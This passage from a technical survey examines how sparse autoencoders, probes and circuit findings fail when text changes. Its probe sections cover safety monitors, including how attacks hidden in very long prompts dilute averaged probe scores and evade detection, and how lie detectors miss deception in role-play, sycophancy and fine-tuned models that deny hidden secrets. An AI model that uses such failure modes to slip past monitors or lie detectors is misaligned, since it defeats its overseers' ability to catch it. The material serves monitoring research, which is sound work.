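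Karne's comparison of Serbian in two alphabets, described earlier, is much better evidence that a latent can miss a concept when only its written form changes. However, Heindrich and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which latents for detecting text about biological weapons carried over well to other languages in some settings. They suggest that this task depends mostly on vocabulary, which may make it easier than answerability.

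### Images

Some of the most encouraging transfer results come from vision. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ImageNet photographs. They then fitted linear classifiers to recognise ImageNet's classes from either a network's original output or the SAE's latents, and tested both on new kinds of picture. Each cell below gives accuracy with the original output, then with the latents.

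| Network | New photographs | Pencil sketches | Difficult photographs | Art and cartoons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 75.0 → 75.5 | 62.2 → 63.4 | 58.2 → 61.8 | 75.2 → 66.3 |
| CLIP | 70.2 → 72.5 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 57.5 → 55.8 |
| ResNet | 68.6 → 66.4 | 28.8 → 25.4 | 5.0 → 2.6 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

The SAE helped in 5 of the 12 comparisons. Olson and colleagues say SAEs do better than the original outputs on shifted images, which is true of DINOv2 on three datasets but too strong as a general claim. They suspect ResNet did worse because it was trained only on ImageNet, and they acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the original classifiers. Because each SAE classifier uses all the latents together, it could stay accurate even if many individual latents changed meaning.

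In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) scored individual latents by how similar their most activating images were to each other. They added penalties to TopK training that made latents more coherent on ImageNet. Without retraining, the new SAEs also had more coherent latents than ordinary TopK SAEs on Open Images, another photograph collection, in nearly every configuration. The paper does not claim that the new SAEs lose a smaller share of their coherence than ordinary ones when the dataset changes. The score also would not detect a change in a latent's theme between datasets, as happened with neuron 221 in BERT, because the latent can be coherent in each.

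### Random seeds

Two SAEs trained on the same text also differ if they start from different random weights. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model with three seeds. They called a latent stable if each of the other two SAEs had a latent whose vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. After a billion tokens, 64 percent of latents were stable with k = 64, 56 percent with k = 128 and 3 percent with k = 256. Every run used the same text in the same order, which probably made matches more likely. They also cite an earlier result in which two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared only about 30 percent of their latents.

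*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* directly compares the effect of changing the seed with the effects of changing other training choices, using 73 SAEs on GPT-2 small. For each pair of SAEs, it measures the percentage of latents in one that have a close match in the other.

| What differed | Latents matched |
|---|---|
| Training text (five pairs of corpora) | 6–29% |
| Seed, with 12,288 latents | 55–56% |
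| Seed, with 3,072 latents | 71–83% |
| SAE design | 43–60% |
| Number of latents active at once | 33–56% |

The lowest figures involve TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories that is very different from web text. But autoencoders trained on OpenWebText and RedPajama, two broad collections, matched on only 24 percent of latents, less than half the figure for a change of seed. The comparison covers one small model, and it inflates all the percentages by letting several latents share the same match.

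A fair test of the corpus's effect would also need two SAEs trained on separate samples of the same corpus, to give the noise floor. Seed comparisons don't provide this because both SAEs see the same text. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on random fractions of one stream of web text and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens from that stream. They counted a latent as recovered only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same reference latent, with cosine similarities above 0.7.

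| Training tokens, Gemma 2 2B | Latents recovered, ReLU | Latents recovered, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that sets the limit over a batch of inputs. Most latents had no close match even though the corpus was the same throughout, so a low match between two corpora doesn't prove that they contain different concepts. These percentages are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2 because the matching rule is stricter and the SAEs had different amounts of data. Given the refusal experiment, the corpus still seems likely to have an effect beyond sampling noise, but nobody has measured how large it is.

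Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so an SAE can pass the usual quality checks while having largely different latents. Ghosh and colleagues matched one pair of latents with moderate similarity, but the first fired on medical words and the second on mathematical expressions and code.

Auditors can predict which latents are fragile without training several SAEs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues used six statistics from a single SAE to predict stability across seeds with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone. The best single predictor was how close a latent's vector lay to its ten nearest neighbours, and latents with closer neighbours were more stable. The closest matches also tended to fire on the same tokens, so the similarity was not only geometric. However, all the SAEs in that study were trained on the Pile, and a latent that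 is stable across seeds may still disappear when the corpus changes.

### Remedies

Training an SAE on text from the intended domain is the most direct remedy, and it worked for refusal. But the SAE trained on chat data did worse on web text, and a deployed model may receive both chat and web text.

*Mixed data* avoids some of that loss. In the formula above, raising a concept's frequency from one token in a million to one in ten thousand makes its latent a hundred times as valuable. Anthropic researchers have reported that adding synthetic text about biological weapons produced more latents on the subject. But the developer has to know which concepts to add, and an auditor looking for a behaviour nobody has described yet can't supply examples of it.

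Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on activations chosen to lie far apart from each other instead of at random. This gave higher automatic explanation scores in 79 percent of comparisons but worse reconstruction. At 5 million tokens, the chosen activations were 29 percent larger on average than those in the full stream, so the SAE was learning from an unrepresentative sample.

*Wider dictionaries* leave more room for rare concepts once the common ones have latents. In the GPT-2 comparison, dictionaries of 12,288 latents contained matches for 73 to 89 percent of the latents in smaller ones. But agreement between seeds fell as dictionaries grew, so some of the additional latents may reflect the starting weights more than the model. The answerability results also show that even 131,000 latents don't help if the search picks the wrong one.

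*Fine-tuning* continues training an existing SAE on new text. Lim, Kim and colleagues compared it with several alternatives. Their own method rotates the dictionary's vectors towards the directions most active in the new text and then refits them, using about 2,000 unlabelled activations. The table shows the normalised fall in the model's score for its output when they removed the 32 most important latents. A larger fall means a more faithful explanation.

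| Method | GPT-2, financial filings | Pythia 1.4B, financial filings | Llama 3.1 8B, prompts that induce false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.667 | 1.690 | 0.789 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.687 | 1.832 | 0.791 |
| Retraining on the new text | 0.797 | 1.848 | not tested |
| Adding a second SAE for the errors | 0.650 | 1.598 | 0.790 |
| Retraining on the model's own output | 0.683 | 1.769 | not tested |
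| Rotating and refitting | 0.809 | 1.946 | 0.794 |

Rotating and refitting did best in all three columns and took seconds on the two smaller models. On Llama, where the SAE came from the public Llama Scope suite and had 128,000 latents, it improved the score by only 0.6 percent. The method doesn't change the encoder, so every latent fires on the same inputs as before. It can't add a missing latent or stop an existing one from firing on the wrong concept. Lim, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a latent's meaning and effects may change when its vector changes, so an auditor would need to recheck the labels.

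Other proposals change the training objective. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) suggests that ordinary training may encourage shortcuts. In tests on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, its masking method improved average concept detection on eight shifted datasets. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) mentions recent penalties on an SAE's weights that increase agreement between seeds. These would make latents more reproducible, but if the training text lacks a concept, no seed will produce a latent for it.

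The largest models in these experiments have 8 or 9 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models. Ghosh and colleagues found the same gap between good reconstruction and poor recovery of latents in Qwen3 8B, so the gap is not confined to very small models. But the direct comparison of web and chat text for refusal used a model with half a billion parameters. Repeating that comparison on a larger model, with several seeds and two separate samples of each corpus, would show how much of the difference comes from the text.

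## Probes trained on one kind of text and used on another

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, a probe learns a single concept from labelled examples. Probes take little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations, so companies can use them to monitor every request a model receives. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings guided the probes Google now runs on Gemini. Users send many kinds of text that such a probe's training data did not include.

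### From activations to a decision

The researcher runs labelled texts through the model and saves the activation xⱼ at each token j, usually from one layer near the middle. The simplest probe is a direction w and a constant b. It scores each token as w · xⱼ and averages over the n tokens:

s = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ + b

The logistic function turns s into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Training adjusts w and b to make p high for texts with the concept and low for the others, by minimising the average of −log p over the first group and −log(1 − p) over the second.

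Averaging is one form of *aggregation*, the step that combines token scores into a score for the whole text. Other probes use only the last token or take the maximum. An *attention probe* learns a second vector q that decides how much each token counts:

s = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · xⱼ), where aⱼ = e^(q · xⱼ) / Σₖ e^(q · xₖ)

Kramár and colleagues first pass the activations through a small network, then add up several such heads. The best aggregation depends on the task. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), using the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, and taking the maximum worked best for social and governance content.

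The last step is to set a threshold. Lowering it catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on separate validation data. Because real attacks are very rare, they gave false alarms on ordinary requests a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. A change of text can therefore break the direction, the aggregation or the threshold, and each has a different remedy.

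### Short training prompts and long test prompts

The monitored model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. No prompt appeared in more than one of the three splits, and some kinds of prompt appeared only in the test split.

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Short attack requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Short harmless questions about security | yes | no | yes |
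| Multi-turn conversations, harmless or attacking | yes | no | yes |
| Long prompts, harmless or attacking | no | no | yes |
| Attacks disguised to avoid detection | no | no | yes |

Even the ordinary requests differed between splits, since the test requests were about coding and the validation requests were not. The long prompts were mostly program code, with the request before, after or between the files. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

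| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless multi-turn prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 1.17% | 4.92% |
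| Attention within ten-token windows, maximum over windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
| Maximum for each of 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 20.85% | 82.14% | 9.84% |

The six probes miss between 8.58 and 13.69 percent of short attacks, but their miss rates on long attacks range from zero to 99 percent. The percentages imply that the test included only about 231 long attacks, and one figure, 1.34 percent, seems to come from a slightly different set. Even so, chance cannot explain gaps this large.

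Training on long prompts almost eliminated the attention probe's long-context misses, but the training cost was 22 times as high because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. It helped much less with multi-turn attacks, where the miss rate fell from 35.91 to 29.34 percent.

No method was best under every shift. The linear probe with a moving average missed the fewest multi-turn attacks in the table, but it flagged three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues chose the windowed attention probe for further experiments, although it missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks. Attackers can also write inputs to evade a monitor, and none of the probes or language models in the study withstood all such inputs.

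### How length changes the score

Suppose an attack contains 50 tokens that score +4, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags a text if its overall score is above 0. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the mean is

(50 × 4 − 150 × 1) / 200 = +0.25

and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the mean is

(50 × 4 − 99,950 × 1) / 100,000 ≈ −1.0

and the probe misses it, even though the 50 tokens score exactly what they did before. The mean drops below zero as soon as the prompt is longer than 250 tokens.

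Attention delays this dilution but doesn't prevent it. If each attack token gets 100 times the weight of any other token, the score is about +3.9 for the 200-token prompt and −0.8 for the long one. The score falls to zero at roughly 20,000 tokens, so an attention probe can do well on every short prompt and still miss an attack hidden in 900,000 tokens of code. In one passage, Kramár and colleagues say that the attention probe flags too much on long contexts, but in their results it flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed most of the long attacks.

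Taking the maximum avoids dilution, since the attack tokens still score +4 however much text surrounds them. But each extra harmless token adds another chance of a high score. If one harmless token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold at random, a 1,000-token prompt has about a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt is almost certain to cause one. Real token scores are not independent, so the increase should be slower. The 20-head maximum probe flagged 1.12 percent of short ordinary requests and 82.14 percent of long ones.

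Averaging within short windows before taking the maximum is a compromise. One stray token scoring +4 among nine scoring −1 gives a window average of −0.5, which raises no alarm, while ten attack tokens in a row, each scoring +4, still average +4.

The two linear probes show that the method of combining token scores can fail while the probe's direction stays valid. Both learn their direction by training on the mean of the token scores, and they differ only in how they combine the scores afterwards. The probe that used the mean caught fewer than 1 percent of long attacks. The one that used the maximum of a moving average caught 98 percent and flagged 14 percent of long harmless prompts, so the direction evidently still separated attacks from harmless code. These results may somewhat understate how well linear probes work, because the researchers had tuned their training setup for larger probes.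 On public datasets, their linear probe reached a median AUC of 0.81, compared with about 0.95 for an ordinary logistic regression.

An auditor can look for the same problem by running the probe on an attack alone and then on the same attack inside a long document, and comparing the scores of the attack's tokens. If these scores barely change but the overall score drops sharply, the aggregation is causing the drop. If the token scores fall, the surrounding text has changed the activations, and a different aggregation may not help.

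Kramár and colleagues also tried using their chosen probe first and sending only the uncertain cases, about 8 percent of prompts, to a language model. This combination had a lower estimated error than either alone, though the estimate was very imprecise. Sending on uncertain cases would do little for a probe that uses the mean, because a diluted attack gets a clearly negative score and so never reaches the language model.

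### What a held-out score leaves open

As with neuron labels, held-out examples from the training collection can't show which property a probe relies on. If every lie in a collection follows an instruction to lie, a probe that detects the instruction and a probe that detects lying classify every example the same way, held out or not.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for malicious requests. The probes correctly classified 98.8 to 100 percent of held-out examples from the datasets they were trained on, but only 7.5 to 34.2 percent of examples from HarmBench and AdvBench. Those two collections contain only harmful requests, so the low percentages could mean either that the probes' directions failed or that their thresholds were too high for the new text. Adding harmless requests in the same style and computing an AUC would separate the two explanations.

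Negation gives a cleaner test, because adding "not" reverses the truth of a sentence and changes little else. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements without negation. From layer 4 onwards, they were nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers generalised well to negated statements, but nobody could have picked out those layers from the held-out scores. The earlier probes probably failed because the early layers represent whether two words belong together, such as a city and its country, which matches truth only in statements without negation.

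A probe can also transfer merely because both datasets share wording that predicts the label. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks for this by training a classifier on only the words of the source dataset and testing it unchanged on the target. It applies the check to a 2023 result by Marks and Tegmark, who found truth directions that carried over between datasets. For most of their datasets, wording alone predicted truth little better than chance. Wording classifiers trained on statements about cities and tested on their negations scored 0.47 and 0.35, where chance is 0.50, so shared wording can't explain a successful transfer from one to the other. This check takes little compute and requires no access to the model.

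### Truthfulness across subjects

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics). The ethics set had about 4,000 statements and the others about 1,200 each. They added two kinds of lying. In the sycophantic set, the model gives up its earlier answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement goes against what the user expects.

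Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. The probes for the five kinds of statement also worked well on one another's data. For example, the probe trained on definitions had an AUC of 0.99 on empirical facts. On the two kinds of lying, their AUC fell to about 0.55, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on all the data together did well on every kind, so a general direction existed that the probes trained on one kind of statement had not learned.

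The sycophancy labels are open to doubt, because a model that defers to someone with a doctorate may have sincerely changed its answer. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, or only confident answers. This makes uncertainty a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out sincere deference.

Further training of the model also affects how well probes transfer. Probes trained on the non-ethical statements reached 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama 70B but only 0.62 in the chat version. A developer who validated a probe on the base model would overestimate how well it works on the deployed chat model.

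An earlier paper, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), had found that probes for different question-answering tasks mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.5 and transferred only when their directions were aligned. Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary cosine is a poor guide because it counts directions in which activations hardly vary. They use a weighted version instead:

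cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √( (w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. Suppose two independent coordinates have variances of 100 and 0.01, and the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The formula gives 0.998, because the second coordinate varies too little to affect the scores much. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, which suggests that the probes' scores are nearly opposite.

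The weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer AUC, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. This is partly expected, because a probe whose scores correlate strongly with those of a nearly perfect probe will itself be nearly perfect. To compute the weighted cosine, auditors need labelled data from the new domain to train the second probe, and they could use those labels to measure transfer directly. Still, the result suggests that low ordinary cosines, including those between the ADE20k and Pascal concept directions, can exaggerate how differently two directions behave.

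Other tests of transfer give mixed results:

- In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on the question set TruthfulQA had AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, although a new probe trained there reached 0.99.
- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on three small models to predict whether an answer was correct. Llama's probes beat the majority guess by 18.9 percentage points on their own dataset and by 15.2 on the others. Those for Gemma and Qwen did worse than the majority guess, on average, after transfer.
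- *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) moved a correctness probe between school-level and olympiad mathematics, keeping the threshold from the first dataset. It beat every baseline in both directions and came close to a probe trained on the new dataset.

Mathematics problems of different difficulty have a lot in common, which probably helped in the last case. In the first two cases, the same method worked on one model and failed on another, so it is hard to predict transfer from the name of the concept alone.

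### Lies in other circumstances

A lie detector may have learned to detect the circumstances in which the lies in its training data were told. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered the same factual questions truthfully as an ordinary assistant and falsely in the role of someone such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The prompt alone therefore revealed which answers were false. The researchers then placed both answers after the same role-play prompt, which removed that clue.

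They also built a test in which the wrong answer follows an instruction and the right one breaks it. For example, when the model is asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, its reply is either "[11]" or "(13)". The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same role-play prompt | Wrong answer follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
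| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to identical prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts, with negations | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts and negations, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes were trained on data in which the prompt also differed between honest and dishonest answers, and they scored below chance once the prompts were the same. The third could not have learned to rely on the prompt, and it still performed well. But it failed the instruction test almost completely, apparently because following instructions and telling the truth went together in its training data. The researchers trained the last probe on examples that separate the two, so its perfect score in the final column is expected, but its 0.976 on role-play is evidence that separating them helped.

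von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by what the ordinary assistant would say. On another definition, a probe that follows the beliefs of the character is not making a mistake. There are probably more confounders as well. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of their confounder tests but scored only 0.171 on role-play with the same prompt.

The probe based on "Did you lie?" comes from a paper of the same name by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026). They asked whether probes trained on lies requested by a prompt would detect lies a model had learned through fine-tuning. They made 13 fine-tuned versions of two Qwen models, each with a secret that it reasons about privately and denies in its answers, such as a belief that the user is female. They trained new probes for each version.

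| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Both probes have an AUC of 0.75 on trained lies, yet one has a balanced accuracy close to chance. Much of this discrepancy comes from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that each probe flagged 1 percent of ordinary responses. If honest and dishonest scores follow normal curves of equal width, a probe with an AUC of 0.75 and 1 percent false alarms catches only about 9 percent of lies, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The best possible threshold would give 0.68. An auditor who saw only the balanced accuracy would wrongly conclude that the probe close to chance had lost nearly all its information.

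The first probe was already at chance when a prompt gave the unmodified model the same secret about the user's gender, so fine-tuning did not cause its drop. The "Did you lie?" probe still reached 0.85 in that test, so fine-tuning probably explains its lower score on the fine-tuned model.

Thresholds can also be wrong without any shift in the data. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt a deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The probe detected 96 percent of deceptive role-play answers at a supposed false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It scored each response by averaging over its tokens, but the released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens pooled across responses. When the threshold was set using scores for whole responses, detection fell to 73.2 percent.

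### Training on more varied text

Training probes on varied text has the best record of helping them transfer to other kinds of text. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes on Gemma 3 scored above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but failed when the writing style changed. Training on several styles raised the average AUC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles left out of training. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes trained on word definitions, which cover many subjects, transferred better than probes trained on city locations.

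Training a probe on more varied text doesn't always help. In *The Confidence Manifold*, joint training on several datasets improved transfer, but by at most 5.2 percentage points for the GPT-2 models. A probe trained on many kinds of text can also fail on a kind missing from its training data, and Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may escape even broadly trained detectors.

Auditors can estimate this risk by leaving a whole kind of text out of the training data instead of a random sample of examples. With seven kinds, they would train seven probes, each on six kinds, and test each probe on the kind left out. The worst of the seven results is more informative than the average, because a monitor's good results on six kinds of lie don't make up for missing the seventh.

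## Circuits found on one set of prompts

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. The evidence for a circuit is causal, but it comes only from the prompts on which researchers overwrote activations.

### From single prompts to a circuit

The most studied example is *indirect object identification* (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Automated methods find a circuit for this in five steps:

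1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version of the same length. For IOI, a random name replaces the second "John", so nothing rules John out as the answer any more.
2. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations. Then run the original again, but give one connection between two components the activation it had on the corrupted prompt.
3. Score the connection by how much the output changes.
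4. Average each connection's scores over the dataset.
5. Keep the connections with the largest averages and drop any that no longer lead anywhere.

The score in step 3 is

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

Here e is the connection, x is the original prompt, x′ is the corrupted prompt, and M_e is the activation that e carries. Y measures the output, usually as the *logit difference*, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

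GPT-2 small, the model in many of these studies, has 32,491 connections, so scoring them all exactly on 1,000 prompts would take over 32 million runs. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates all of a prompt's scores at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts.

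To check a circuit, researchers give every connection outside it the corrupted activations and see how much of the model's behaviour survives. Faithfulness is

f(C) = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(G) − m(∅) )

where m is the average logit difference for the circuit C, the full model G, or a model in which everything is corrupted (∅). If these are 2, 3 and −1, the faithfulness is 3/4. It can exceed 1 if the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, and it can fall below 0.

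Through step 3, each result is a measurement on one prompt. Step 4 averages these measurements to make a claim about a task. An invented example shows how this step can go wrong.

| Connection | Effect when people have names | Effect when people are letters | Average, half of each | Average, 70% names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
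| D | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

If the researcher keeps two connections, the circuit found on the balanced dataset is A and B, although no prompt uses both. On a dataset with 70 percent names, the circuit is A and C. The model is the same in both cases, so the change in the mix of prompts is enough to change the circuit. D matters on every prompt, but neither circuit includes it.

### Resampling the prompts

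In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) computed exact scores for every connection in GPT-2 small on IOI and on a task about choosing a later year. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

The average can still be reliable despite this variation. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error of the average is about 5 percent if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10 percent if the standard deviation equals the mean. Errors of this size only affect connections close to the cut-off in step 5. But a model with tens of thousands of connections can have many near the cut-off, and losing one can remove others that led only to it.

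Méloux and colleagues tested how much the circuits change by repeating the search with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They changed the prompts by bootstrap resampling, by making new datasets for the same task, and by paraphrasing. *Error* is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's. *Overlap* is the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

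| Change to the prompts | Error, all results | Overlap, all results | Error, same five cases | Overlap, same five cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.440 | 0.561 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| New dataset | 0.300 | 0.790 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrase | 0.150 | 0.799 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The paper's own averages, in the two middle columns, are not quite comparable because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for one task, subject–verb agreement. The last two columns use only the five combinations of model and task that all three conditions share, and the bootstrap still does worst.

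Méloux and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise, because the averages depend on which prompts a bootstrap sample leaves out or repeats. They infer that the mechanism is somewhat more robust to rewording than to resampling. This explanation is plausible for paraphrases, which can keep the same underlying cases, but it doesn't work for new datasets. A fresh sample of the same size has as much sampling noise as a bootstrap sample, plus any real shift in the data, so its circuits should be no more stable.

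Something else probably differed between the conditions, such as the number or variety of prompts. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits in vision models became steadily more stable as the dataset grew. On IOI, the circuits for Llama 3.2 1B had an error of 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 on new datasets, which also suggests that the data differed. The table is therefore weak evidence that paraphrasing is harmless.

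When circuits are small, a low overlap score can also reflect a difference of only a few connections. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the bootstrap overlap was 0.67 and the circuits had about 20 connections, so two typical circuits shared 16 of them. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one of their eight bootstrap results meets this criterion, and that circuit has a single connection.

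The circuit found also depends on the analyst's settings. For the year task in the chat version of Llama, two settings of EAP-IG gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three, yet had similar errors of 0.20 and 0.19. Across 330 circuits for the same task in GPT-2 small, 464 connections appeared at least once, but only 94 appeared in 30 percent or more of the circuits. *CIRCUS* (2026) uses such frequencies to sort connections into core, contingent and noise. This shows which connections depend on the settings, but a connection can recur under every setting just because the prompts never changed.

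### A method with less sampling noise

Some of the instability comes from the way EAP-IG estimates scores. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proposes a replacement, CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient, while CEAP multiplies the change in each step by that step's gradient and adds up the results.

If an activation rises by 0.9 while the gradient is 1, then by 0.1 while the gradient is 5, the output changes by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. CEAP also gives 1.4, but EAP-IG gives 1.0 × (1 + 5)/2 = 3 because it weights the two gradients equally, regardless of how much the activation changes at each.

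For each task, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, and were no less faithful.

CEAP did not remove the effect of wording. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts, written from several templates. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase this task, which may partly explain why their paraphrase results look so much better. Wu and colleagues also looked at single prompts, whereas averaging over mixed templates can hide the groups.

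They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. This goes beyond the evidence, because several templates shared each of the two circuits, so the number of circuits may grow much more slowly than the number of templates. The warning still holds in practice, since nobody can yet predict which templates will share a circuit. Training models with most of their weights set to zero, which makes circuits smaller, did not produce a single circuit for all the templates.

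Wu and colleagues are less concerned about faithfulness varying between individual prompts. For one prompt, the circuit's faithfulness differed from 1 by 0.27 with 31 connections and by about 80 with a larger circuit. Such large gaps mostly arise when the corrupted prompt barely changes the model's output, which makes the denominator of the faithfulness formula close to zero. Reporting the raw difference in logits alongside faithfulness would expose these cases.

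### One circuit for two tasks

A circuit's high score on a whole dataset doesn't show that the model treats all of it the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing tasks. In one test, half of the 600 prompts were sums such as "10 + 50 =". The other half were *entity binding* prompts, where the model reads which box each object is in and then has to name the contents of one box. Each circuit kept the top 5 percent of connections in Llama 3.1 8B.

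| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on sums | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's own circuit is nearly useless on the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both because it is mostly a union of the two, like the circuit of A and B in the invented example. Of its connections, 28 percent appear in both single-task circuits, 15 percent only in the circuit for sums, 55 percent only in the circuit for entity binding, and 2 percent in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's faithfulness could mistake it for a single mechanism.

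The result held for all ten combinations of model and task pair tested with EAP-IG, and in one test that measured each connection's effect directly. With the cruder EAP, it failed in two of nine cases. In one of them, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on sums but only 0.08 on entity binding, so averaging sometimes favours one mechanism and loses the other.

### Variants of one task

The same problem can go unnoticed in datasets that people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of entity. IOI prompts, for example, could have three people instead of two, or "Person X" instead of "Mary". They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on related variants, which gave 136 pairs.

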